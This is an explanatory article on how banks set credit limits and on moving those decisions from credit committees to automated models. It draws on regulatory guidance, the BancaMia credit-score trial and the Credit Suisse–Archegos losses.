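# Replacing credit committees with automated models in setting bank credit limits

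## How banks set credit limits and what a model can take over

A credit limit is the most a customer or counterparty may owe a bank under one arrangement. Credit cards, shop overdrafts, manufacturers' loan facilities and hedge funds' trading accounts all have one. Traditionally, a loan officer set small limits, and large ones went to a credit committee, a group of bank staff who jointly approve, change or refuse proposed lending. Banks now leave many of these decisions to a limit model, a statistical or machine-learning model whose estimates they use to set or adjust limits.

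According to *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015), Bierman and Hausman had formulated a model by 1970 for deciding both whether to grant credit and how much, and managers of card portfolios regularly use models to automate decisions. It is much less clear how large a loan models can handle, whether the people still involved can catch a bad limit, and how readily they accept a model's mistakes.

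Setting a limit also differs from approving a loan, which is a yes-or-no decision. To set a limit, the bank chooses an amount, which it can review for as long as the account stays open. A decision to raise, lower or keep an existing limit is called a limit adjustment, and a card issuer may make several over the life of one account. Evidence about approvals therefore applies only partly to limits.

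### Four kinds of borrower

Credit card limits are well suited to automated models because the accounts are small and numerous, and each one produces new data on spending and repayment every month. One wrong limit costs the bank little, but a wrong policy applied to a million accounts can cause large losses.

A bank has less information for setting the limit on a small-business credit line, which the firm draws on and repays as its cash flow changes. The firm's accounts may be sparse or out of date, so lenders rely on soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record or verify, such as a judgement of the owner's honesty. In the *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, both small and large banks described their approach as cultivating relationships and saw it as a competitive advantage.

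A bank has relatively few large corporate borrowers, lends them large sums and negotiates terms with each one. Defaults are rare, so a model has few to learn from. When the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union's agency for common banking rules, consulted on a draft of its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), some respondents objected that the largest corporate clients want tailor-made loans that strict rules cannot accommodate. A large company may also borrow through several subsidiaries and from several departments of the same bank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *General credit risk management* (2026), guidance from the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, therefore calls for an overall limit on each group of connected borrowers. A model that scores one account at a time will miss the group unless the bank has linked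 the records.

A trading counterparty, such as a hedge fund that holds derivatives with the bank, may have no loan from the bank. The amount it would owe if it failed depends on market prices at the time. The limit therefore has to cap an estimate, often potential future exposure, which is roughly how large the bank's claim could grow in a bad but plausible market. The Basel Committee wants banks to calculate such measures over several time horizons, because exposure can jump, and wants limits to reflect the risk of selling off positions after a default. A committee could not do these calculations by hand, and models have long done them. The open question is who decides how much of the measured exposure to accept. The EBA's loan guidelines exclude derivatives, so the Basel text is more useful for this kind of limit.

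### A proposal on its way through the bank

A hypothetical furniture manufacturer has a credit facility of 5 million and wants 8 million to build up stock. Its relationship manager, whose job is to bring in business, passes the request to a credit analyst. The analyst writes a paper on the purpose of the money, the source of repayment, the firm's record, its projected cash flow under various scenarios, its place in its industry and the collateral. The Basel Committee lists much the same items, and adds integrity and reputation for first-time borrowers. It suggests references from known parties as one way to check these, but warns that familiarity alone is no reason to lend. The committee's principles date from 2000, and the revision of April 2025 made only limited technical amendments, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BCBS updates principles for the management of credit risk* (2025).

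The paper supports an internal risk rating, which often guides the limit, so better-rated borrowers may be allowed more. Who can approve the limit depends on delegated authority, which is the size and type of decision that a person, committee or model may make without referring it upwards. In this imaginary bank, a branch manager can approve up to 250,000 and a regional credit officer up to 2 million, so the manufacturer's 8 million goes to the committee.

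Many loans never reach a credit committee. In 2022 the FDIC asked banks how many levels of approval they required, at minimum, for their highest-volume small-business loan product, excluding credit cards and government-guaranteed loans. At 79% of banks, one level or an automated approval was enough. Another 17% required two levels, and 4% required three or more.

The committee reads the paper and questions the people behind it. It may agree to 8 million, offer 6.5 million, ask for more collateral or refuse. The EBA expects a bank to document how its committees work, including whether they vote by unanimity or simple majority. Open Risk Manual's online page *Credit Decision Making* reproduces the wording. Some banks give the head of risk management a veto, which can block a loan but not force one through. These banks should consider extending the veto to other risk staff so that it can also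 be used at lower levels.

After the vote, the bank records who contributed and who decided. Someone enters the new limit in the bank's systems, and the Basel Committee wants that person to report to managers independent of both the sales side and the approval side. The bank then monitors what the manufacturer owes against the limit and reports any excess to management. A year later, the analyst updates the paper and the limit comes up for review. The EBA expects regular reviews of this kind for at least medium-sized and large enterprises, according to Open Risk Manual's *EBA Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring*.

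Involving this many people takes time and money. Banks do it partly because of the agency problem, a conflict between the bank's interests and those of the employee who decides for it. A relationship manager on a bonus for loan volume gains from the 8 million now and may have moved on by the time it goes bad. The Basel Committee warns against pay that rewards short-term profit while staff breach limits. Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making* reproduces the EBA's rule that nobody should take part in a credit decision if they have a personal relationship with the borrower or an economic interest in the outcome.

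During the EBA's consultation, some respondents pointed out that people in rural areas served by small regional banks usually know one another. The complaint is fair, and it shows a difficulty with soft information. The person who can best judge an owner's honesty often has a reason to distort the judgement. A model has no bonus or personal ties to influence it, but it can use only what someone has recorded about the owner, and the managers who choose its cut-offs may well earn bonuses themselves.

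### The same decision without the meeting

To adjust card limits automatically, a bank might collect each customer's payments, balances, use of the existing limit and credit bureau score once a month. The limit model uses these data to produce estimates, above all of the probability that the customer will default. The bank's systems then apply decision rules, which are fixed policies for turning a model's estimates into a limit. An exclusion might bar any increase for customers who missed a payment in the past six months, and a cap might keep every increase to at most half the existing limit.

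People use a good deal of judgement in writing those rules. When a bank says that a model sets its limits, it usually means a model and a policy together, and either can cause a bad limit.

A member of staff may review a case because data is missing, the proposed limit exceeds the model's delegated authority, or the customer asks. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* mentions requests for a higher limit and requests to review an automated refusal. In a case review, a person examines one decision, before or after it takes effect. If the reviewer changes what the model recommended, the change is an override. In all other cases the model's decision stands, and the bank relies on portfolio monitoring, which is human oversight of a model's results over many decisions, without examining each one. For instance, staff compare predicted defaults with actual ones, or look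 for a group of customers whose balances are growing faster than their payments.

The sum at the centre of the process is expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in default × amount owed at default

Suppose a bank is considering raising a card's limit from 2,000 to 3,000, which would bring in 36 of extra income. Customers of this type have a 4% probability of default and owe 80% of their limit when they default, and the bank loses 75% of that debt. At the old limit, the amount owed at default is 1,600 and the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.75 × 1,600 = 48. At the new limit, the amount owed is 2,400 and the expected loss is 72. The increase therefore adds 24 of expected loss and 36 of income, a net gain of 12. The Basel Committee also expects banks to hold capital against unexpected losses and to take that capital into account in their decisions, so a careful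 bank would not treat the whole 12 as profit.

The gain would disappear if the probability of default at the new limit were 4.67% instead of 4%, because the expected loss would then be 84. The example holds this probability fixed, but a higher limit can itself raise the risk of default. In the personal-loan data of *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025), risk rose more steeply with the limit for middling borrowers than for strong ones.

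That effect is hard to estimate, even with more data of the same sort. *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the outcome under a different limit is always unobservable. If a bank gives a customer a limit of 3,000, it never sees what the customer would have done with 2,000. It can't simply compare customers with high and low limits either, because it gave the high limits to people it already thought safe. Averages can also hide differences in how customers respond. In the paper's example, two customers each make three purchases totaling \$90, and after a limit increase each spends \$150. A model of average spending would treat them as identical, even though one spread the extra over all three purchases and the other put it all into a single expensive one.

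### Who decides, and who looks

Banks can divide this work between a model and people in roughly four ways, which differ mainly in what a person sees before a limit takes effect.

In the most cautious arrangement, the model informs a committee. Venezolano de Crédito, a bank in Caracas, is an unusually well-documented example. Its risk committee met every two weeks to consider a randomly selected group of credit card holders. It set a single percentage increase in credit limits for the whole meeting, then decided for each customer whether to grant it. In *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning*, Pestana and Areyan (2025) trained models on 10,000 of these decisions from five years (7,454 increases and 2,546 refusals). They chose XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, over a neural network. The neural network matched the committee slightly more often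 (95.6% of cases against 94.9%), but XGBoost had a lower cost of errors by their measure and was easier to explain to regulators.

They then compared the chosen model with the committee on 153 new cases from the first half of October 2024. The committee granted 116 increases and the model 120. Pestana and Areyan report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

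Because both sides' decisions were yes in more than three-quarters of cases, chance alone would produce agreement in about 65%. A kappa of 0.81 implies that they agreed in 143 of the 153 cases, or 93%.

The model agreed closely with the committee, but this doesn't show that either was right, because the model learned from the committee's decisions and not from whether customers repaid. The cost measure also treats the committee's decisions as correct. Whenever the model granted an increase that the committee had refused, Pestana and Areyan counted the customer's entire new limit as lost. This assumes that every such customer would have defaulted, although the probability of default in the worked example above was only 4%.

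In one disagreement, the committee refused a customer a limit increase that the model would have granted. A committee member explained that the main reason was age, since younger customers seemed riskier. The bank had deliberately left age out of the model's data. Only the customer's later repayments could show whether the committee was drawing on experience or on prejudice, and the study did not track them. Pestana and Areyan write that their findings enabled the bank to automate its limit adjustments, but they also report that the committee uses the model in its analysis, which is a smaller change.

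A bank goes a step further when the model recommends a limit and a single person decides. The paperwork may look much the same, but the reviewer now starts from the model's number, which is easier to accept than to challenge. A low override rate is then hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

People reviewing a model's proposed limits can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, without enough checking. For example, a reviewer may pass a limit because the model proposed it, even though the file contains an obvious mistake. Researchers have tested for this bias in experiments on loan reviewers. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A loan officer who sees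 the model fail once and then cuts every limit it recommends may lose the bank more money than the original failure did.

At the next stage, the model sets the limit and refers exceptions to a person, so most customers get a limit that nobody has looked at. Reviewers spend their time on unusual cases, but the bank's own rules define what counts as unusual. If the model makes an error that those rules don't detect, the case never reaches a reviewer. The part of the definition about silence matters here because a reviewer can easily take an empty queue to mean that all is well.

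Finally, the model may decide every case while people monitor only the portfolio. This is hard to avoid for small card limits, because reviewing a case can cost more than the 12 that the increase in the example would earn. The weakness is that mistakes show up late. A customer who received too high a limit in January may not default until the autumn, and by then the same policy may have raised thousands of other limits. Monitoring is also a poor way to find a single customer with an absurdly low limit, because one account barely changes an average.

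Banks mix these arrangements. The same lender may let a model set card limits but send every corporate facility to a committee. The FDIC found little automation in American small-business lending in 2022, apart from credit cards. One bank in ten had a scoring system that could automate at least part of the underwriting for some of these loans. Fewer than one in thirty let such a system approve loans by itself, and fewer than one in a hundred did so for a loan of \$250,000.

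### Delegated authority for a model

The Basel Committee wrote its paragraphs on credit approval for decisions made by people. It says banks should designate who has the absolute authority to approve credit, match that authority to the individuals' expertise, and record which people or committees made each decision. A bank that lets a model approve limits can presumably comply by naming who is responsible for the model, but the Committee does not say so.

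The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s guidelines, which have applied since 30 June 2021, do not require banks to have a credit committee. Banks had complained that the draft seemed to assume one, and argued that an individual with properly controlled authority could decide just as well. The EBA replied that it is up to each bank to allocate responsibilities and decision limits. It also added text explicitly recognising automated models for small loans to consumers and to small and medium-sized businesses, provided the bank governs the models properly.

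A model holds delegated authority much as an employee does. A bank must set out the powers and limitations of each decision-maker "and of any automated models", according to the wording in the Open Risk Manual. Employees need training, expertise and seniority to match their authority. For models, the EBA instead requires a set of controls, which Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* reproduces. The bank must understand the model's method, data, assumptions and limitations. It needs procedures to detect bias and keep the input data sound, and it must be able to trace how the model produced an output. It should compare past predictions with actual outcomes, provide for overrides and escalation to more senior staff, and document how it monitors the effect of automated decisions on overall portfolio quality. The EBA also advises banks to consider an interpretable model where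 staff or customers will need explanations, according to Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*.

These demands are sensible, but a bank could meet nearly all of them on paper with reviewers who never change a decision. It could have a procedure for overrides but no staff with the time and confidence to use it.

The EBA's draft would have had banks limit both the number of approvals made under delegated authority and how long that authority lasted. Respondents objected that a cap on the number would slow down service to corporate clients, and the EBA agreed that it might not be feasible. The final version refers to the size of approvals and to time limits. This change matters more for models than anyone in the consultation seems to have realised. Limits on size and time are enough for a loan officer, because an officer with authority up to 10,000 can get through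 only so many files in a week. A model with the same authority can raise the limit on every eligible card in the bank overnight, and each increase will be within its authority. The EBA lists "quantitative limits" among the controls on automated models, so a bank could cap the total that a model may add in a month, but the EBA does not tell banks to do so.

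## BancaMia in Colombia: credit committees that were given a score

In late 2010 BancaMia, a for-profit bank in Colombia, tried using a model only to inform its credit committees, which is the most cautious way to use one. Paravisini and Schoar randomised which loan applications came with a credit score, and they describe the trial in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2015). The trial covered applications for new loans, not later adjustments to a limit. It is still closer to limit-setting than most evidence on approvals, because these committees spent most of their time deciding how much to lend.

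### Small loans and a busy committee

BancaMia makes unsecured loans to very small firms, such as restaurants, shops and taxi businesses. In October 2010 it issued 20,119 loans, averaging just under US\$1,300. Its borrowers have no audited accounts, so loan officers visit them and estimate their finances. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Although the result is a number, it is soft information because nobody else at the bank can easily check it.

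The committee consisted of the officer who had made the visit, that officer's boss, the branch manager, and one or two credit specialists. They could change a loan's amount and length, but headquarters fixed the interest rate. When they could not decide, they referred the application to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. Loans above 8 million pesos, a little over US\$4,000 at the time, went to the regional manager in any case. Referrals were expensive because a regional manager's basic wage was four to eight times a loan officer's. The regional manager also supervised between 15 and 80 offices and had to decide without the officer in the room.

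Committee members earned bonuses that rose with the number and value of loans their branch issued and fell when more of that money was overdue. A loan counted towards the bonus whether the committee or the regional manager had approved it, so members lost no bonus by passing a hard case to the manager. This created an agency problem, because the committee saved itself effort while the bank paid for the manager's time. Paying only for the committee's own decisions might have been worse, since members would then have had a reason to rush the hard cases. Paravisini and Schoar (2012), in *Tracing the Effect of Scores on Small Loan Production*, also list firing and promotion as implicit incentives for staff.

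In the group of applications without scores, committees refused one of the 298 they decided (0.3%). They changed the amount in 92% of approvals according to the paper's text, although one of its tables gives 70%. The average change was US\$266, or 17% of the average request. Increases and cuts nearly cancelled out, so approved loans averaged 97.5% of the amount requested. Refusals were rare because officers had already turned away poor prospects and advised risky borrowers to ask for less.

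### Three procedures, chosen at random

A consulting firm used BancaMia's past applications and repayment records to build a score that estimated the probability of default. All the inputs came from the file that the committee already had. Some were facts, such as the borrower's age, years in business and late payments over the past three years. Others were the officer's own ratings, for example of how well the owner knew the business or how stable the income was. Paravisini and Schoar tested the score on loans made after the period used to build it and found that borrowers with higher scores defaulted more often.

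The trial ran for four months in eight urban branches and covered 1,421 applications. When the committee reached each application, a research assistant in the room drew a random number and told the members which procedure to follow. The officer had already gathered the information, so nobody could tailor the file to the procedure.

- **No score (335 applications).** The committee decided as usual.
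- **Score first (563).** The committee saw the score before it began.
- **Score later (523).** The committee made an interim decision, knowing that the score would follow immediately. It then saw the score and could change its mind.

The score-later procedure distinguishes between two ways a score might help. If it helps only by giving the committee new information, members have little reason to work hard before they see it, so they will probably make careless interim decisions and revise many of them. If the score instead gives members a reason to use what they already know, they will probably decide more cases before they see it and then stick to their decisions.

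### More decisions and fewer referrals

Without scores, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. In the two groups with scores, that share was 4.6 percentage points (about 42%) lower. Referrals to the regional manager fell by 48% and requests for more information by 27%. These are large percentage declines from small counts, since the no-score group produced only 16 referrals and 21 requests.

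Committees also spent an extra 0.76 minutes on each application, on top of an average of 4.7. The extra time went mainly to cases that were already slow, and both the time and the additional decisions were concentrated among the larger loans. Paravisini and Schoar interpret this as extra effort on hard cases, which is plausible. For every 100 applications, a committee of three or four people would spend four to five extra hours of staff time in total and avoid four or five referrals or return visits. BancaMia's managers regarded those referrals and visits as a substantial cost, but nobody estimated the amount, so the net saving is uncertain.

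The number of loans issued did not change. Committees refused slightly more applications when they had scores, but Paravisini and Schoar infer that managers, or the same committees at a second meeting, would have refused these anyway. If so, the scores affected who made the decision more than the outcome.

### Before and after the score appeared

In the score-later group, committees were 3.9 points more likely to reach an interim decision than committees in the no-score group were to reach a final one. Once they had seen the score, the difference rose to 5.2 points. So about 75% of the gain came before anyone had seen a score. The committees then left nearly all their decisions alone:

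| Interim choice | Applications | Choice after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 483 | 482 approved, 1 sent to the manager |
| Refuse | 8 | 8 refused |
| Get more information | 20 | 20 unchanged |
| Send to the manager | 12 | 7 approved, 5 unchanged |

After seeing the score, committees changed only one of their 491 decisions to approve or refuse, but they approved seven of the 12 applications they had meant to refer to a higher level. Those seven approvals are the closest the trial comes to showing that committees relied on the score. A good score may have reassured members, or given them a way to justify the decision if the loan went bad. Paravisini and Schoar do not report the scores of those seven applications or whether the borrowers repaid. None of the 20 requests for more information changed, since the score was based on information already collected and could not supply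 new facts about the borrower.

The table also leaves out changes to the loan amount, which matter more for credit limits. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports these figures, which the 2015 version omits. Committees had already changed 81.8% of requests at the interim stage, and they changed the loan amount in 22.8% of score-later cases after the score appeared. The later changes were small, averaging US\$36, and the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. That average seems to include the loans left alone. If so, the changed loans moved by about US\$157 each, or roughly a tenth of a typical loan. "Almost never revised" is therefore true of whether to lend but not of how much.

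### Incentives or information

Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by changing incentives. Nobody's pay depended on it, so the incentive must have come from somewhere else, and they suggest several possibilities. A loan officer may find it harder to exaggerate the merits of a friend's business when a score is about to appear. Referring an easy case may be more embarrassing once everyone can see that it was easy. A score may also make members bolder by giving them a defence if the borrower defaults. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, which matters to the bank because a committee that works harder when colleagues can check its work is more useful than one that approves loans because the score gives it an excuse.

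The 2013 version includes a small model of how doubt affects the size of a loan. The probability of default is L × θ², where L is the loan and θ measures the borrower's riskiness. The committee's best loan is then

L = (R − 1) / (2Rθ²) − (σ / θ²) × √(λ / R)

Here R is what the bank gets back per dollar lent if the borrower repays, σ is how hard the borrower is to judge, and λ is what it costs the bank to get effort out of the loan officer. The first term is the amount that a manager who knew the borrower's risk exactly would lend. The second is how much less the committee lends because it is unsure of that risk. For example, if loans are measured in thousands of dollars, R is 1.25 and θ² is 0.05, the fully informed manager lends US\$2,000. If σ × √(λ / R) is 0.025, the committee lends the same borrower US\$1,500.

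A score could shrink the second term by making the borrower easier to judge, which lowers σ, or by making the officer easier to motivate, which lowers λ. Either change would lead to larger loans for a given borrower and fewer referrals, so it is impossible to tell from final outcomes which one occurred. The argument therefore depends heavily on the interim decisions.

The score-later results call for some caution because the procedure differed from the usual one in two ways. The committee expected a score, and its first decision was not binding. A provisional "approve" is easier to give than a final one. Paravisini and Schoar would reasonably reply that careless interim decisions should have led to more revisions. But people often stick to a position they have just taken in front of colleagues, especially when the score gives them no strong reason to change it. An extra group that made provisional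 decisions with no score to follow would have settled the question.

The results over time are also hard to explain by incentives alone. In the first month, the share of cases decided was 8 percentage points higher for committees with scores than for those without. By the third month the gap had disappeared. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to work out the score from the file, so they treat their main estimates as lower bounds. But if members worked harder because a score was about to expose them, guessing it privately should not have had the same effect on applications that would never get a score. The catch-up makes more sense if the committees had learned something from the scores or had got into the habit of settling hard cases.

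The score contained some new information even though it used the same file, because it weighted each item by how borrowers across the bank had repaid. A branch committee could know this only roughly.

The 75% figure is also rough. The two estimates behind it are not statistically distinguishable, and the gain after the score appeared is a net six applications out of 523. Expecting a score probably made committees more decisive, and incentives are the best available explanation, but the trial doesn't measure their share precisely.

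The study provides even less evidence about automation bias or algorithm aversion. A committee that keeps its decision after seeing a score may have ignored it or already agreed with it. Agreement was likely here because the score and the decision were based on the same file. Deference can be observed only when the model and the people disagree, as in experiments that give reviewers conflicting machine advice. Paravisini and Schoar do not report how often the score and the interim decision disagreed, or whether the later changes in loan amounts followed the score.

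### Whether the loans got better

In the trial, scores made no detectable difference to repayment. After twelve months, 9.5% of borrowers in the no-score group were more than 30 days late, against 8.8% in the score-first group and 8.9% in the score-later group. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The average loan size did not change either.

Indirect evidence suggests that committees divided the money better with scores. In the 2013 version, Paravisini and Schoar found that the link between loan size and default was 28% weaker with scores, and in their model a weaker link indicates that the committee judges risk more accurately. IPA's *The Impact of Computer-Generated Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, goes further and describes larger loans to safer borrowers and smaller loans to riskier ones. That interpretation is reasonable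 but depends on Paravisini and Schoar's model.

Because the no-score group seemed to be learning from the others, Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight pilot branches with eight similar branches that had no scores. They matched the branches on the number and total value of their loans, average loan size and average borrower score just before the pilot. Using 18,270 loans, they compared how each set of branches changed during the pilot weeks. In the 2015 version, they report that the share of loans in default fell by 1.2 percentage points, about an eighth of the 9.5% rate in the no-score group. The return on lending, measured as money collected divided by money lent, rose by 1.5 points and varied less from loan to loan. The branches made about as many loans as before, for about the same total, to borrowers with similar scores.

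If those gains are real, they are worth more to the bank than the saving in managers' time, but the evidence for them is fairly weak. The results on default and return are significant only at the 10% level, the pilot branches were not chosen at random, and there were only sixteen branches in all. In the 2013 version, the loan-level estimate of the fall in default was also only 0.65 points and indistinguishable from zero. The share of money in default, which matters more than the share of loans to a bank deciding how much to lend, did not fall at all. Repayment got no worse, which gives some reassurance that scores did not make committees discard useful soft information, but the comparison is not strong enough to show that lending became more profitable.

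### Whether scores centralise lending

Economists have disagreed about how a score should affect a bank's hierarchy. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who works hard to learn about local firms. If headquarters then moves the money to Tulsa, the effort is wasted, because the officer cannot prove that the Little Rock borrowers were good. Soft information, which others cannot verify, therefore suits small banks where the person who knows the borrower controls the money. When officers can give their bosses information that can be verified, a large hierarchy works better, and officers may even work harder to win more funds. Stein mentions credit scoring as one way to make information about small businesses verifiable.

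Two other theories point towards decentralisation. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to make decisions from effective control over them. Giving subordinates more control encourages initiative, but the boss loses some control. The balance depends partly on how well the boss can measure performance, so a bank might give its committees more control if a score makes them easier to check. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, describes firms in which ordinary workers handle common problems and pass harder ones to specialists. Workers should pass fewer problems upwards if a tool makes information easier to use.

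BancaMia's committees did pass fewer applications upwards, as Garicano's theory predicts, and Paravisini and Schoar present this as a force working against the one Stein describes. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because BancaMia was already a large hierarchy with 143 branches, and Stein expects verifiable information to make staff in such a bank work harder, which they apparently did. The trial could not show whether headquarters would later use the scores to move money between branches or take decisions away from them. It lasted only four months, and the bank kept its bonuses, interest rates and 8-million-peso rule unchanged throughout. The committees made fuller use of the authority they already had, but were not given more.

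### Taking the committee away

All three procedures kept the committee, and Paravisini and Schoar write that their results "have nothing to say" about systems that completely replace its judgement. Testing such a system would take a trial in which a machine decides some applications alone, such as one at a United States car lender. BancaMia would also have needed a rule for setting loan amounts, which the committees had been deciding case by case.

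The loan officer would also be a problem. At BancaMia, the officer chose which applications to bring forward, advised borrowers on how much to request and supplied the ratings that went into the score. The score predicted default about as well during the pilot as before, so there was no sign that officers had begun to distort their ratings, but they still had to defend each application to their boss. Paravisini and Schoar cite work by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, which found that officers distorted the information they entered when a score alone decided and they earned a fee for each loan. A bank that dropped the committee and kept BancaMia's bonuses would be relying on figures from someone who gains when the loan is approved, with no committee to question those figures.

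## Credit Suisse and Archegos: a committee that did not enforce its limits

A bank that does not trust a model to set its largest limits usually has a committee set them. Credit Suisse did so with Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about \$5.5 billion. The bank's systems had shown Archegos exceeding its limits for much of the previous year, and a committee of senior staff had discussed the problem twice.

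The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which draws on an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for the bank's board. A report commissioned by a board may be lenient towards the bank's most senior people. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, points out that the report never mentions the committee responsible for passing important risks up to the executive board. The report is detailed and unflattering about events lower down in the bank. The UK regulator later reached similar conclusions, but it relied partly on the report.

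### How the bank measured what Archegos might owe

Archegos mostly used total return swaps, in which the bank pays the client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank interest and any fall in the price. The bank normally buys the shares itself, so that it neither gains nor loses when the price moves. But if the client defaults after the price falls, the bank bears the loss on the shares it holds.

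Initial margin is collateral that the client deposits at the start to protect the bank. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the rate for Archegos from an average of 20% of the position to 7.5%. It did so because the swaps were then mostly bets on falling prices, which offset the shares Archegos had bought through another part of the bank. During 2020 the swaps turned into bets on rising prices, but the bank kept the low rate. The margin was also a fixed dollar amount, so it shrank as a share of the position whenever prices rose. By September 2020 it averaged 5.9%.

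Credit Suisse set two limits on this risk. The first capped potential exposure, an estimate of what a client could owe after a bad market move, minus margin. The bank calculated it at 95% confidence, which means it ignored the worst 5% of outcomes. At the start of 2020, this limit was \$20 million for Archegos. The second capped scenario exposure, the client's loss after a fixed fall in share prices, minus margin. That limit was \$250 million, and the standard test assumed a fall of 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets and Japan.

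Credit Suisse lowered Archegos's scenario exposure by testing for a smaller fall in share prices and by counting bets against the whole market as an offset. Suppose a fund has swaps on \$1,000 million of American shares and has deposited \$75 million. A 30% fall would cost it \$300 million, so its scenario exposure is \$225 million. If the bank tests for a 20% fall instead, the exposure drops to \$125 million, although the fund has changed nothing. If the fund also bets \$500 million on a fall in the whole market, the bet earns \$150 million in the 30% test and cuts the exposure to \$75 million. But if only the fund's own shares fall by 30%, the bet earns nothing and the bank is exposed to the full \$225 million.

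### A year of breaches

The potential exposure figures moved violently:

| Date | Potential exposure (US\$ million) | Limit (US\$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | 203 | 20 |
| 24 August 2020 | 528 | 20 |
| End of December 2020 | 31 | 20 |
| 27 January 2021 | 721 | 20 |
| 12 February 2021 | 517 | 50 |
| 5 March 2021 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 12 March 2021 | 227 | 50 |

Scenario exposure reached \$604 million in mid-July 2020, more than twice the limit, and was over the limit almost every week from then until the default.

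Two groups were supposed to act on these numbers. An independent credit risk department set the limits. A risk team inside the trading business set the margin, dealt with the client and had to keep the client within its limits. In late August the credit risk department insisted that Archegos add no more to its large positions at existing margins. The head of the business's risk team responded by asking for the milder 20% test. The department agreed, though Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit.

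The counterparty oversight committee first met on 29 September 2020. Credit Suisse had created it after another fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost the bank \$214 million. Its members included the heads of the trading businesses and senior risk officers. Their papers showed that at the end of August the bank's potential exposure to Archegos was \$395 million and its scenario exposure was \$921 million. They heard that Archegos borrowed about twice as heavily as similar funds and held a few very large positions.

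The head of the business's risk team told the committee that a plan was already in place. New trades would need more margin, Archegos had moved \$500 million of hard-to-sell shares elsewhere, and the team would discuss extra margin for one-sided portfolios. The swaps would also move to a different UK subsidiary with a higher tolerance for risk, but this would not reduce the group's possible loss. The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes and to bring Archegos back at "a future meeting", but set no deadline. It also asked for a comparison of the margin the bank held with what its standard rules would require, but nobody produced one.

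Over the next five months, the bank mostly adjusted the limits to fit the client. In October a senior risk officer temporarily raised the first UK subsidiary's scenario limit for Archegos from \$400 million to \$900 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the UK bank regulator's account of its penalty, the new limit was only \$100 million below the limit for clearing houses and governments with the top rating. British credit staff had noted drawbacks, but the officer never received their notes. Early in 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's internal credit rating and raised its limits in the same review. The new potential exposure limit of \$50 million was five times the guideline for a fund with that rating.

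In February, the credit risk department pushed for more collateral and suggested \$1 billion. The head of the business's risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The team asked Archegos for \$750 million and got \$500 million. It also learned that Archegos would owe another \$3 billion if the bank applied the dynamic margining rules it already used for the client's ordinary share purchases. These rules recalculate margin as prices and positions change. The investigators found no evidence that the team shared the \$3 billion figure with the credit risk department. Instead, the team drafted gentler terms that would have raised about \$1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored them.

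At its second discussion, on 8 March 2021, the committee heard that Archegos's swap positions totalled \$20 billion, compared with \$5 billion for the next-largest client. It decided to move Archegos to dynamic margining "within the next couple of weeks". If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, staff were to ask Archegos for \$250 million, less than a fifth of what the bank's gentler proposal would have raised. The bank never collected the \$250 million, and nobody at the meeting could later recall how the committee had arrived at that figure.

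Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos \$2.4 billion in gains on its swaps, as the contract required when Archegos asked. Archegos's largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, began to fall sharply on 22 March. On 24 March Archegos told the bank that it could not meet the next day's margin call, and on 26 March Credit Suisse began selling the shares.

### What went wrong in the model, the committee and the chain of authority

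The model estimated exposure poorly. Credit Suisse had changed its method of calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and some of the large readings that followed came from faulty data. Staff got used to investigating high readings before acting on them, or to dismissing them. They had better grounds for this apparent algorithm aversion than most people who distrust a model. Even the \$721 million reading in January, which specialists confirmed as valid, was about an eighth of the eventual loss. Three weeks before the default, the estimate was close to zero. The extra \$500 million of margin explains part of that drop, and the investigators suspected that the model had also treated Chinese companies' shares as American because they traded in dollars.

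The scenario test was also too optimistic. It assumed that all shares fell together, so Archegos's bets against the whole market made a handful of huge holdings look safer than they were. An analyst also influenced the output of the bank's rating model by entering Archegos's borrowing as four to five times its capital instead of the actual six, which the analyst judged too harsh. The true figure would have lowered the rating by another notch.

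Still, both measures were far over their limits for months, and the committee knew it. At BancaMia, committees made more decisions when they had a score, but Credit Suisse's committee already had plenty of numbers and a clear enough paper. A better paper, whether an analyst or an AI system drafted it, would probably not have changed much. Members tended to speak only about clients of their own business and left Archegos to the people who already dealt with it. One member told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth". The committee may even have done harm, because attendees took its discussion as a sign that somebody was managing the risk. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March.

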